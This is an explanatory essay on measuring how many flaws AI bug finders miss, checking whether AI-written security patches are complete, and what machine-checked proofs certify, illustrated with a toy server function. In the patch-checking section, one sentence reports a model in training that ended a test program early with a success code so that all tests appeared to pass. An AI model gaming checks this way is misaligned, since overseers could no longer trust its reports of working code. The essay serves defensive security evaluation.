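| 2 | 26% | 50% | 64% |
| 3 | 7% | 48% | 64% |

Three clean reports are quite reassuring if the misses are independent. But if some flaws escape every tool, further reports soon add very little, and the probability in the middle column never falls below 47%. Running the same scanner again may help a little, because a language model's reasoning varies between runs. A scanner with another model, other instructions or another way of checking suspected flaws is more likely to have different blind spots.

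Variety helps just as much when there are many flaws to find. In the earlier example, one finder had a 12% chance of catching all 20 flaws. Adding a second, equally good finder that misses flaws independently of the first raises that chance to 82%.

Curl's history supports using varied tools, though it can't show how independent they are. AISLE found flaws that Mythos and Codex Security had missed, and Anthropic's new scanner then found a serious one that AISLE had apparently missed. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg writes that audits help ensure there are no blind spots in the code or the development process. He also points out that people and AI systems examine curl every day, and the project doesn't know how many. Those who find nothing probably seldom report it, so most clean results never become usable evidence.

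A clean report also becomes outdated as the code changes. Curl's September release contained more than 300 bug fixes, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 5 September, and any of them could have introduced a new mistake. Repeated audits can catch both new mistakes and old ones that earlier tools could not detect.

### Evidence that the risk has fallen

The number of vulnerabilities a project publishes is a poor measure of whether audits have made it safer. In May the curl team estimated that it might publish 55 in 2026. By 18 September, according to Stenberg's weekly email, it had published 45 and had at least 20 more waiting. With the 24 from October and the 19 listed as pending in his email of 5 December, the total is likely to be 88. Many of these flaws were old and far more people were looking for them, so the high count doesn't mean that curl became more dangerous during the year.

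A quiet period is no better as evidence. One week in November brought eight new reports and no confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's email of 21 November. Two weeks later, Anthropic's scanner produced another 25 findings. It rated them all Low, and the team had not yet assessed any of them.

The low severity of recent findings is more encouraging, and may mean that the serious flaws are nearly gone. Apart from the High-severity flaw, every vulnerability in the October release was Low, as were the five the maintainers accepted from Anthropic's November batch. After that batch, Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that the project might reconsider taking part in the scans if the findings remained so trivial. But High-severity flaws were already rare in curl before AI tools became good, so a few months without another would be weak evidence that few remain. And because curl has raised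 its threshold for a Low rating, the number of confirmed vulnerabilities could fall even if the tools kept finding the same kinds of problems.

A better test would be to run a new and different finder, with a fixed budget, on both the audited version of a program and the version from before the audits. The test would count only flaws already present in the older version, so that new mistakes don't distort the result. If the new finder discovered far fewer serious flaws in the audited version, the audits would have removed flaws that someone else could find. If it discovered nearly as many, the audits would have removed mostly flaws that the new finder would have missed anyway.

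Comparing projects would provide still stronger evidence. A scanning programme with more applicants than it can handle could choose at random which half to scan first. Independent researchers who didn't know which projects had been scanned could later spend the same effort on each and count the serious flaws that remained. Successful attacks would be the most direct measure of harm, but they are rare and often go unnoticed. The Hacker News found no reports of attacks using curl's HTTP/2 flaw, so counting only attacks would have made the months before the flaw was discovered look like a success.

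## How can one measure the flaws that an AI bug finder misses?

Measuring a bug finder's recall requires knowing how many vulnerabilities the software contains, and ordinary use of the tool never reveals that number. Anthropic's findings could have the same high confirmation rate whether the models had found nine tenths or one tenth of the vulnerabilities in those projects.

Software that researchers choose for its known flaws tends to contain unknown ones too. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to trigger particular old flaws in open-source programs, and the agents accidentally found ten others that nobody had known about.

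An AI bug finder's reports alone don't show how many flaws it missed. To estimate that number, people can plant flaws in code and count how many the finder reports, run it on old code whose flaws have since been discovered, or compare its reports with another finder's on the same code.

### Planting flaws

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting errors in the early 1970s, a method now called *error seeding*. Suppose someone plants 10 flaws in the imaginary server, and a finder reports 8 of them plus 4 that were already there. It found 80% of the planted flaws. If it finds the original ones at the same rate, those 4 are 80% of 5, so one remains. In general:

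original flaws in total ≈ original flaws found × (flaws planted ÷ planted flaws found)

The estimate is only as good as the assumption that planted and original flaws are equally hard to find.

One simple way to plant a flaw is to delete the length check from the repaired `echo`. To show that the flaw is real, the tester sends the six-byte message to both versions. AddressSanitizer should stop the altered server and leave the repaired one running. The project's usual tests should still pass on the altered version, because a change that breaks normal use is too easy to notice.

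LAVA, a system that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues presented in 2016, automated this on a large scale. It runs a program on a sample input and looks for input bytes that the program reads but hardly uses. It then adds code that uses those bytes to reach outside a block of memory, but only if they equal one particular value. Since LAVA picks the value, it can produce the triggering input at once. But the flaws all look alike, each with a comparison to an arbitrary number followed by a bad memory access. Within a few years, fuzzers good at solving such comparisons found nearly all the flaws in LAVA's best-known test set, which was weak evidence that they would find the mistakes programmers actually make.

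Magma, a 2020 benchmark by Ahmad Hazimeh and colleagues, instead uses 118 real past flaws, which they put back into recent versions of seven open-source projects. They also added small checks that record whether an input reached the flawed code and whether it met the conditions for the flaw, so a tester can distinguish flaws that were never reached from those that were reached but not triggered. However, the surrounding code has changed since the original flaws, so some may no longer be possible to trigger. Counting those as misses makes a finder look worse than it is.

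Some newer benchmarks use a language model to write the flaws. The model can remove a check in a way that looks like a programmer's slip and supply an input that should trigger the flaw. Ordinary code then runs that input on both the original and the altered program. This method takes little work and avoids LAVA's telltale pattern. But the model that writes the flaws and the model that looks for them may have learned similar patterns of mistakes, which would make the measured recall too high. Using different models for the two jobs should reduce this problem, though models trained on much the same code may still share those patterns.

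### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test with planted flaws so far is the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analyzed the results using the contest's database.

The organisers planted 63 flaws in widely used projects such as curl and the network analyzer Wireshark, 40 of them in C and 23 in Java. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelled on past ones, so that no language model could have seen the answers in training. For 30 of the flaws, the systems only had to examine a given code change and the code around it. The other 33 could be anywhere in a project. A flaw counted as found only if the system submitted an input that made the program fail, and the organisers supplied the harnesses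 for running it.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%. At the semifinal a year earlier, the figure was 22 of 59, or 37%, according to AIxCC's slides. DARPA first announced that the final contained 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, which raised the detection rate from 77% to 86% although the systems had found nothing more. So the total can be uncertain even when the testers planted the flaws.

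The 86% also combines the results of seven systems. The winner, Team Atlanta, had 43 different triggering inputs accepted, so it found at most 68% of the planted flaws on its own.

Many misses had little to do with the ability to recognise a flaw. Compiling Wireshark for the contest took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the systems. One flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once discarded inputs that worked. Five separate overflows in a single function caused such similar crashes that some systems treated them as duplicates. But neither the systems nor ordinary fuzzing could trigger two flaws in curl that lay behind several steps of encryption or encoding. A planted test therefore measures a whole system under particular conditions, and the same model might score very differently in a system that had more disk space or ran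 each input more than once.

Some of the planted flaws were also unnatural. A few were backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in hacking contests, and a programmer could fix them by deleting them. Others were easy to reach. Zhang, Park and colleagues found 34 of the 63 flaws with ordinary fuzzing and no language model. These included 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted, 25 by the later count. Mills's formula then gives an estimate of 25 × 63 ÷ 54, or about 29 original flaws, which would leave only four undiscovered. That is hard to believe for some two dozen large projects. The High-severity flaw that Anthropic found in curl in September 2026 had already been in curl's releases for six months when the final took place.

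The formula fails here because each planted flaw had to be triggerable through one of the supplied harnesses and make the program visibly fail. Google's free fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, had already been running such harnesses on many of these projects for years, so most of the original flaws of that kind were probably gone. At best, the estimate of four applies to flaws that resemble the planted ones.

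### Old code whose flaws are now known

Testing on old code avoids the need for artificial flaws. Testers run the finder on a version from a few years ago and count how many of the vulnerabilities reported since then it finds.

Microsoft tested its scanner MDASH against known vulnerabilities in two parts of Windows. In clfs.sys, which handles log files, the scanner found 96% (which works out to 27) of the 28 vulnerabilities that the company had confirmed over five years. In tcpip.sys, which handles network traffic, it found all 7. Microsoft also tested the scanner on StorageDrive, a small driver that it uses in job interviews for security researchers and that contains 21 planted flaws. The scanner found all 21 and raised no false alarms. Microsoft has never published the driver's code, so models are unlikely to have seen it in training.

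A perfect score on 21 flaws doesn't prove perfect recall. If a finder's true recall is r and it finds or misses each flaw independently, it finds all 21 with probability r²¹. The lowest recall that would still give a perfect score 5% of the time satisfies

r²¹ = 0.05, so r = 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.87

The result therefore supports a recall of at least about 87% at 95% confidence. This is the rule of three again, with flaws in place of test runs. The same reasoning gives a lower limit for the other two tests:

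| Test | Flaws found | Recall supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| StorageDrive, planted flaws | 21 of 21 | at least 87% |
| clfs.sys, past vulnerabilities | 27 of 28 | at least 84% |
| tcpip.sys, past vulnerabilities | 7 of 7 | at least 65% |

Claims of much higher recall need much larger tests. A finder would have to find all 299 flaws in a test to support a recall of 99%. It would have to find all of about 600 to support 99.5%, which would give it a good chance of catching every one of 20 flaws.

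These limits account only for chance, and they hold only if the flaws in the test are representative of those the finder will face later. There are reasons to doubt this for all three tests. Whoever wrote the StorageDrive exercise presumably chose flaws that a good candidate could find in an interview. The 21 flaws are also all in one small driver, so a finder that understands the driver well may find them all together, in which case they provide less evidence than 21 independent flaws would.

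The Windows cases have a different problem because they include only vulnerabilities that somebody managed to find. Suppose clfs.sys had contained another 28 that nobody has found yet because they are harder to find, and the scanner would catch only half of those. Its recall would then be 41 of 56, or 73%, while the historical test would still show 96%. The test could also understate recall, since an AI system may find vulnerabilities that people overlook, and the test doesn't count them.

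The scanner may also have been built using the vulnerabilities it was tested on. Microsoft developed its specialised agents by studying past CVEs and their patches. In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta and now heads the company's new lab for such research, explains that his group looks for vulnerabilities its agents would have missed and creates new agents to catch them. If the group studied the cases used in the test, the result partly measures how well the agents had learned those cases. Microsoft doesn't say whether it excluded them from the group's study, but it does warn that the 96% doesn't predict how well the scanner will find future vulnerabilities in clfs.sys.

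Language models may also have seen old flaws in their training data, since open-source projects publish their fixes and often explain them. Keeping a test out of the training data takes a lot of work. Experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs for *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026). Models had to reverse engineer these programs, working out what they did from the compiled form alone. Comparison experiments confirmed that results depended on whether models could have seen a program's source code before. The size of the effect may be different for finding flaws in source code, but models can rely on what they saw in training for that task too.

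The cleanest historical test uses vulnerabilities that become known only after the finder has run, because nobody can have tuned the finder to them and no model can have learned them. This means waiting months or years, by which time the finder is probably out of date. The test also omits vulnerabilities that nobody has found.

A single percentage can also hide large differences between bug classes. Kim says that a general model catches more than half of what MDASH finds, but that these are mostly fairly shallow flaws and the specialised agents find others that the general model would miss. He considers two kinds of flaw still difficult to find: side channels, which leak secrets through something like the time a calculation takes, and mistakes in following a formal standard. A scanner that regularly misses both could achieve high recall on a test made up mostly of memory errors.

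### Comparing two finders

Testers can also estimate the total without knowing a single flaw in advance. Ecologists count the fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For software, two finders examine the same version of a program. Suppose one reports 30 genuine flaws, the other reports 20, and 10 are on both lists. The second finder caught 10 of the first one's 30, or a third. If it catches a third of all flaws, its 20 reports are a third of 60:

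estimated total = 30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60

Together, the two finders reported 40 different flaws, so an estimated 20 remain unseen.

The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. If 7 flaws had happened to appear on both lists, the estimated total would be about 86, and with 13 it would be about 46. It is also difficult to tell which reports describe the same flaw when two tools give it different names or attribute it to different lines. And no flaws can be fixed between the two searches, because the second finder can't report a flaw that is already gone. The method is therefore hard to use on a project like curl, which fixes what one tool reports before the next one starts.

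The method assumes that a flaw on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is usually false, because some flaws are easier for everybody. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, and each finder catches 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones:

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually present | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each finder | 40 | 10 | 50 |
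| Found by both | 32 | 2 | 34 |

The estimated total is 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74. Together the finders have reported 66 different flaws, so the estimate puts the number still unreported at about 8, while the actual number is 34. The second finder caught 68% of the flaws on the first one's list only because most of them were easy to find. Its recall for the whole program is 50%.

The AI Cyber Challenge provides a known total against which to check the method. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the planted flaws, and the seven systems found 54, including 32 that fuzzing also found. The estimated total is therefore 34 × 54 ÷ 32, or about 57, while the true number was 63. Fuzzing and the systems together found 56 flaws, so the estimate implies that they missed only one or two, when they missed seven. The systems all did some fuzzing themselves, so they tended to find and miss some of the same flaws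 as the fuzzer.

Finders that look for different things cause the opposite error. If one specialises in memory errors and the other in login checks, their lists hardly overlap and the estimate can be far too high. But two AI finders built on similar models are more likely to be good at finding the same flaws, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Reproducing a flaw from a description

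The best-known scores for AI bug finders come from CyberGym. Its standard form doesn't measure recall, because the agent is given a description of the flaw, usually with a rough location and a cause. The agent succeeds if its input makes AddressSanitizer or a similar tool stop the old version of the program but not the fixed version.

Wang and colleagues also defined easier and harder settings. In the easiest, the agent sees the patch as well. In the hardest, level 0, it gets no description and has to find a flaw, which is much closer to an audit. Companies mostly publish results for the standard setting, level 1.

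Those results have kept rising in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos scored 83.1% in April, and Microsoft's scanner reached 88.45% in May. In August the security company TrendAI reached 97%, nearly four points above the previous leader (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark*). A newer version of Microsoft's scanner has scored 96.5%, but that figure includes crashes caused by flaws other than the one described.

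When scores are near a benchmark's maximum, small differences between them mean little. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* points out that some failures come from mismatched tools or contradictions between a description and its patch, so a gain from 90% to 95% may only reflect tuning to the benchmark. depthfirst sells security tools, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, similarly noticed that benchmarks with scores near the maximum had hidden how much better Mythos was than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

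Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* breaks down the 52 flaws its newer scanner failed to reproduce. The scanner never detected 8 of them, its own checking agents dismissed another 10 as false alarms, and it couldn't build a working input for the other 34. Most of these failures came after detection, so a test of recall should count the flaws a finder detects separately from those it reports.

Much of the scanner's success in finding flaws depends on the description, though, and a real audit has none. When Microsoft examined the failures of the scanner's earlier version, it found that in 82% of the cases where the scanner had looked in the wrong part of the code, the description was vague and named no file or function.

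The selection of flaws also favours the finder. CyberGym takes all its flaws from OSS-Fuzz, so each is a memory error or something similar that a fuzzer could trigger. CyberGym could not include a flaw like the one in wolfSSL, which accepted forged certificates without crashing. All 1,507 flaws were also public by April 2025. Wang and colleagues found no strong sign that 2025 models did better on flaws they could have seen in training, but today's models have probably had the chance to see all of them.

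Newer benchmarks omit the description of the flaw. Vals AI's CyberBench gives the agent the code and a program to run but no hint about it. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on finding, triggering and repairing 920 flaws in 139 projects. The typical project has about 613,000 lines of code, and the typical fix changed seven lines. Agents were good at writing patches but had trouble finding and triggering the flaws. These flaws also come from OSS-Fuzz, so both benchmarks measure recall only for the kinds of flaws that fuzzing finds.

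A model can be much better at reproducing known vulnerabilities than at finding unknown ones. Mythos scored 83.1% on CyberGym, but a month later it found one vulnerability in curl and missed at least ten, so the scan's recall was at most 1 in 11, or 9%. Curl is an unusually hard target, though, and Mythos would probably have done much better on a project that nobody had examined with AI before.

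## How can one tell that an AI-written patch is complete?

Checking that a patch is complete raises the same problem as certifying that software is secure, on a smaller scale. One run can show that the reported exploit no longer works, but the patch is complete only if no input can reach the flaw. *PoCo* (2025) points out that a correct patch has to block every path an attacker could take, while an exploit needs only one.

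### A patch that stops one message

Suppose an AI agent receives the report about the original `echo`, with the six-byte message that has 255 in front, and adds this line:

```c
    if (msg[0] > received) return 0;
```

The reported message now fails the check, because 255 is greater than 6. But `received` counts the length byte as well as the text. If an attacker sends "hello" with 6 in front, the message passes, since 6 is not greater than 6. The function then copies six bytes of text when only five arrived, and the server sends out one stray byte. The attacker may be able to collect more by varying the length of the message. The patch also mishandles an empty message, because the new line reads a length byte that doesn't exist.

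The correct check handles the empty message first, then compares the length byte with `received - 1`. Adding this check only to `echo` may still leave the server vulnerable. For example, if another function, `log_text`, copies the same text into a log and trusts the same length byte, the check in `echo` doesn't protect it. The underlying cause is that the server accepts messages with a false length, so it is better to check the length once, when the message arrives.

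*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. The compiler should pack long lists of arguments into an array, but a wrong constant made it skip this step in one case. The code that ran the program still expected an array and read out of bounds. The developers corrected the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check where the crash occurred, in an operation on text. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar operation on arrays still read out of bounds, and some inputs that had never crashed still gave wrong results.

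### What each check rules out

The weakest evidence for a patch is that the reproducer no longer works. A program that fails to build doesn't crash either, so *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as blocked only if it ran and failed. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) also removes the patch to confirm that the exploit works again. All 23 AI patches in its small trial passed this check, but the faulty patch for `echo` would pass it too.

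Running the project's existing tests rules out damage only to the features they cover. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example of a flawed patch that passes such tests. PHP's `range()` function crashed when it received a number and an array. One possible patch rejects mixed types, but PHP is meant to accept a number and a piece of text such as '0', which it converts. This patch and the developers' own fix both passed the existing tests, and only a test that the developers added with their fix could distinguish them. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the tests. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a model in training that was asked to make all tests pass and learned to end the test program early with a success code.

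Fuzzing near the fix means varying the reproducer and watching for failures. For `echo`, a fuzzer that tried every value of the length byte would reach 6 within 256 runs. AddressSanitizer would then report the stray byte if the message was in a block of exactly six bytes. Shen and colleagues used a fuzzer that follows the path of the original crash before branching off. In ten minutes it typically found 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with 4 for ordinary fuzzing. But a fuzzer that only sends messages to `echo` would never reach `log_text`.

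An AI agent can also attack the patch. In P2Patch, one agent writes a patch and another tries to get around it. Every successful attack becomes a test that the final patch must pass. The attacker got around the patch in 41 of 101 runs, each time after the patch had blocked the original exploit. The system didn't check whether each new attack took a different route, so 41% is an upper limit on how often the attacker found one. The search ran for at most four rounds, and in four runs the attacker was still succeeding in the last one.

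*Variant search* looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, such as in `log_text`. In his interview with Microsoft, Taesoo Kim says that finding a bug similar to a past one is an example of a well-defined task for an agent. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the five overflows planted in one function of shadowsocks, a networking program, all followed the same pattern. Three systems recognised the pattern and so could patch overflows there without having an input that triggered them. But a variant search that finds nothing has all the limits of a clean report.

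A patch that made `echo` return nothing to anybody would pass all of these security checks. Comparing the old and new versions on harmless inputs would expose it, but a correct patch sometimes changes behaviour on purpose. Shen and colleagues therefore compared each AI patch with a version that people had repaired carefully by hand, which is possible in a benchmark but not with a newly discovered flaw. Eighteen patches from OpenAI's Codex failed only this comparison, and a manual review found that all 18 were wrong.

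The strongest evidence is a proof that the patched code has the required property. But if the specification requires only that `echo` never read outside the message, the version that returns nothing also satisfies it, so the specification has to require a reply too.

### How many passing patches are wrong

*PatchBench* shows how much the stronger checks add. Shen and colleagues gave 11 agents 213 repair tasks in C and C++. They chose flaws whose proper repair lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so an agent couldn't just patch the place where the program crashed. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of the project and altered the code around it, so a remembered patch wouldn't fit. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol did best. In the table, a patch counts as correct if it passed every automatic check and the researchers then found no fault when they reviewed it by hand.

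| Checks passed | Patches, out of 213 tasks | Share of these that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| The original crash is gone | 207 | 57% |
| Variant inputs no longer crash the program either | 174 | 67% |
| The program also behaves normally on harmless inputs | 126 | 93% |

For a flaw of this kind, a patch that makes the reproducer fail is therefore only slightly more likely to be correct than incorrect. The most common mistake, in 41 of the 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check, was a guard near the crash that didn't cover other routes. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task increased the share of tasks solved only from 59.2% to 61.5%. The tasks were deliberately hard, so patches for ordinary flaws are probably correct more often.

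Le and colleagues used 112 past bugs from 84 projects without selecting for hard ones in this way. They ran each AI patch against the tests the developers had written for their own fix. Of the patches that stopped the crash, 38 of 87 (44%) from Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 33 of 101 (33%) from the newer Opus 4.7 failed those tests. Failing such a test doesn't always mean the flaw is still there, because a patch may fix the flaw but reject valid input, as the strict patch for PHP did.

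In DARPA's 2025 final, the seven systems together patched 43 of the 63 planted flaws and 12 of the 25 real ones they discovered. The organisers checked the submitted patches by hand after the contest, according to *PatchIsland* (2026). The share of correct patches ranged from 23% to 100% across teams, but this range overstates the differences in skill, because the two lowest scores, 23% and 32%, came mostly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. The team with 100% filtered its patches strictly and fuzzed each one for five minutes before submitting it. Team Atlanta reached 84%.

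Zhang, Park and colleagues also ran two simpler AI patchers on the planted flaws, outside the contest. Two experts reviewed the patches that built correctly, stopped the reproducer and passed the project's tests. They judged 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code wrong, and 26 of 57 from an agent taken from Team Atlanta's system. Overall, 42% were wrong, compared with 7% of the Codex patches that passed all the checks in *PatchBench*. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, but *PatchBench* also tested variant inputs and compared outputs.

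Some of these mistakes would be hard to notice without knowing the program. For endless loops, agents often added a fixed limit on repetitions instead of correcting the condition that should have ended the loop. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures. In Wireshark, patches confused the length given in a packet with the length the program has verified, the same mistake as the original one in `echo`.

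### Incomplete repairs before AI

This problem predates language models. Automatic repair tools of the 2010s, such as GenProg, changed a program until it passed a set of tests. The patches were often *overfitted*, meaning that they passed those tests without correcting the fault. Zichao Qi and colleagues showed in 2015 that most of the published patches from three such tools amounted to deleting functionality. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a study in which repair tools produced testable patches for about 20% of real vulnerabilities. About 44% of those patches fixed the flaw without breaking anything, so the tools repaired roughly one vulnerability in eleven.

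People write incomplete fixes too. In 2011, Zuoning Yin and colleagues estimated that 15% to 24% of the fixes they sampled from large operating systems were wrong. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists vulnerabilities that needed a second CVE because the first fix was incomplete. One of these, in PyYAML, a Python library for reading configuration files, let attackers run code.

A particularly long-lived gap was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A file in an archive could have a name such as `../escape.txt`, which made the library write it outside the chosen folder. In 2016 the developers required every file's full path to begin with the path of that folder. But if the chosen folder was `/tmp/x/target`, the path `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` also passed the check, so an attacker could still write into a neighbouring folder whose name began with "target". The developers closed the gap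 nine and a half years later, mainly by including the slash after the folder's name in the comparison.

Iranmanesh and colleagues found such gaps in 40 of the 101 official fixes they examined. That is close to the 41 AI patches that their attacking agent got around, but the two figures aren't comparable, because people wrote the attacks on the official fixes by hand. A fairer comparison uses the same attacks on both. The researchers wrote 390 for the 101 flaws:

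| Who wrote the patches | Attacks blocked, out of 390 |
|---|---|
| The projects' developers | 324 (83%) |
| Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, in one pass | 257 (66%) |
| P2Patch with the same model | 300 (77%) |

Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and P2Patch blocked a larger share of the attacks with GLM 5.2, so stronger models may already match the developers. The percentages also depend on which attacks the researchers thought of. AI patches don't always have the same gaps as human ones. For 24 of the 40 flaws with an incomplete official fix, P2Patch with Haiku 4.5 blocked every attack that the official fix had let through.

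### What CodeMender and similar systems check

CodeMender is Google DeepMind's agent for repairing vulnerabilities. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in the six months to October 2025. Since July 2026, Google has also used it to write patches for memory-safety flaws that OSS-Fuzz finds in C and C++ projects. Kilian and Ingram explain in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) that the agent explores several possible causes before writing a patch. The system then checks that the program compiles, that the crash is gone and that the functionality tests still pass. For now, Google engineers also review the patches before maintainers see them.

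In Zhang, Park and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the patches that passed roughly these three automatic checks were still wrong. CodeMender may do much better, since it uses newer models and, according to Particle News, also fuzzes the result, compares the old and new versions and has another agent criticise the patch. But Kilian and Ingram don't say how many patches the engineers reject, which would be the most useful figure for judging the automatic checks. Google also sells CodeMender to companies. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* describes a version in which language models judge whether a patch preserves existing functions, and the customer's developers approve the patch.

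CodeMender can also add annotations that tell the compiler how long each piece of memory is, so the compiler can insert bounds checks. DeepMind applied these annotations to parts of the image library libwebp and says they would have blocked a well-known attack from 2023. In `echo`, annotating `msg` this way would stop both the message with 6 in front and the one with 255, without anyone having to anticipate either.

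Microsoft plans to generate exploits for the flaws its scanner finds and use them to test the patches it generates. Kim calls this a very objective measure of whether a patch is valid. It is objective for the exploits tried, but a patch that blocks all of them may still leave another way to exploit the flaw, as the 41 runs in P2Patch showed.

### More incomplete fixes, or earlier discovery?

According to daniel.haxx.se, a few of the patches that Anthropic's scanner suggested for curl in November were almost exactly what the project needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the findings arrived, 11 of the 41 real problems still had no fix.

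Stenberg observed that researchers use AI tools to examine curl's newly announced fixes. This practice is already changing how soon people notice that a fix is incomplete. If people had examined the plexus-utils fix this closely in 2016, they would probably have found the gap within days. Iranmanesh and colleagues traced 14 gaps that projects eventually closed, and half of them had lasted more than two years. Another nine were still open in August 2026, although attackers may not be able to reach some of them.

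But attackers can use the same method. A published fix shows them where the flaw was, and an incomplete fix leaves them a way in while users believe the problem is solved. Smaller projects may also have no friendly researchers checking their fixes.

AI will probably increase the number of incomplete fixes because it produces many more fixes. Whether it also increases their share depends largely on what maintainers require before accepting a patch. Maintainers who accept any patch that stops the reproducer will let many bad ones through. Stronger checks need not cost much. P2Patch cost an average of $2.09 per flaw, compared with $0.45 for a single attempt at a patch, although someone still has to review the result.

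A fair test would have reviewers attack AI-written and human-written fixes for similar flaws in the same projects, spending equal effort on each fix without knowing whether an AI or a human wrote it. Counting how many fixes later need a second fix won't settle the question, because the count rises when more people look for gaps.

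## What does a machine-checked proof of security certify?

The argument that the repaired `echo` never reads past the end of a message took one short paragraph, yet it covered every message a client could send. A *machine-checked proof* is the same kind of argument, written in steps small enough for a program to check each one. An exploit lets anyone confirm that software is vulnerable without trusting the person who found the flaw, and a machine-checked proof lets them confirm that a flaw is absent without trusting the person who wrote the proof, as long as people agree on exactly what it proves.

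### Why an untrusted AI can write the proof

Finding a proof can take years, and no method finds one for every safe program, but checking a finished proof is mechanical. Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) contain a small program, the *kernel*, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. Lean's creator puts such a kernel at a few thousand lines (de Moura, 2026, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*). That is short enough for people to audit in full and to rewrite in other languages as a cross-check. People don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because the kernel will reject a proof with an invalid step, however convincing it looks.

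Two other widely used tools are Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and Verus, which checks programs written in Rust. Both turn the program and its specification into logical formulas and use an automatic solver to check whether the formulas always hold. This saves the user a lot of work but requires trusting the solver, a much larger program than Lean's kernel.

### A proof that `echo` stays in bounds

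To show every memory access, the version below copies the text with a loop instead of calling `memcpy`:

```c
/* precondition: msg has exactly `received` readable bytes;
                 reply has room for 255 bytes */
size_t echo(const unsigned char *msg, size_t received,
            unsigned char *reply)
{
    if (received == 0 || msg[0] > received - 1) return 0;
    size_t length = msg[0];
    size_t i = 0;
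    /* invariant: i <= length, length <= received - 1,
                  length <= 255 */
    while (i < length) {
        reply[i] = msg[i + 1];
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return length;
}
```

A *precondition* is what the caller must guarantee before the function starts. A *loop invariant* is a statement that is true every time the program reaches the loop's test. With a good invariant, an argument about one pass through the loop covers every pass, whether there are three or 255.

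The first access reads `msg[0]` in the check. C evaluates the part after `||` only if `received` is not 0, so the message has at least one byte and the read is in bounds.

The invariant is true when the program first reaches the loop because `i` is 0, a single byte can't exceed 255, and the check has ensured that `length` is at most `received - 1`.

The program enters a round only if `i < length`, so `i + 1` is at most `length`, which is at most `received - 1`, the index of the last byte received. The read is therefore in bounds. Since `length` is at most 255, `i` is at most 254, the index of the last place in `reply`, so the write is in bounds too. Then `i` grows by one but is still at most `length`, and nothing else in the invariant has changed, so the invariant holds at the start of the next round. The loop also ends, because `length - i` shrinks by one each round.

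In Lean, the step about the read looks like this:

```lean
theorem read_in_bounds (received length i : Nat)
    (h1 : length ≤ received - 1) (h2 : i < length) :
    i + 1 < received := by omega
```

The first three lines state the claim. `omega` searches for proofs of such arithmetic facts, and the kernel checks any proof it finds. If someone weakens `h1` to `length ≤ received`, which is all that the faulty patch for `echo` guaranteed, the proof fails. It should fail, because the message "hello" with 6 in front makes `length` and `received` both 6, and the program then reads one byte too far when `i` is 5.

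A complete proof also needs a formal model of C to connect the code to the arithmetic, and it has to show that every caller of `echo` meets the precondition. Even then, it proves only that the accesses are in bounds. Proving that `reply` holds a true copy of the text when the function finishes requires a *postcondition*, a statement of what the function guarantees at that point. It also requires another precondition, that `msg` and `reply` don't overlap in memory.

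### What proofs cost when people wrote them

Writing such a proof for a real system used to take years. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its 8,700 lines of C do what an abstract specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, nearly half of which went into tools and libraries. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes the proof as about ten times as much work as designing and writing the kernel.

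Later proofs extended the result to the compiled program and to security properties. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), these properties include access control and *non-interference*, which means that information flows between programs only where the policy allows it.

CompCert is a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, who proved that the programs it compiles behave as their source code prescribes. By 2009 the work had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. With such a compiler, a proof about source code also applies to the compiled program, so nobody has to assume that an ordinary compiler is correct.

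### What AI can prove about code now

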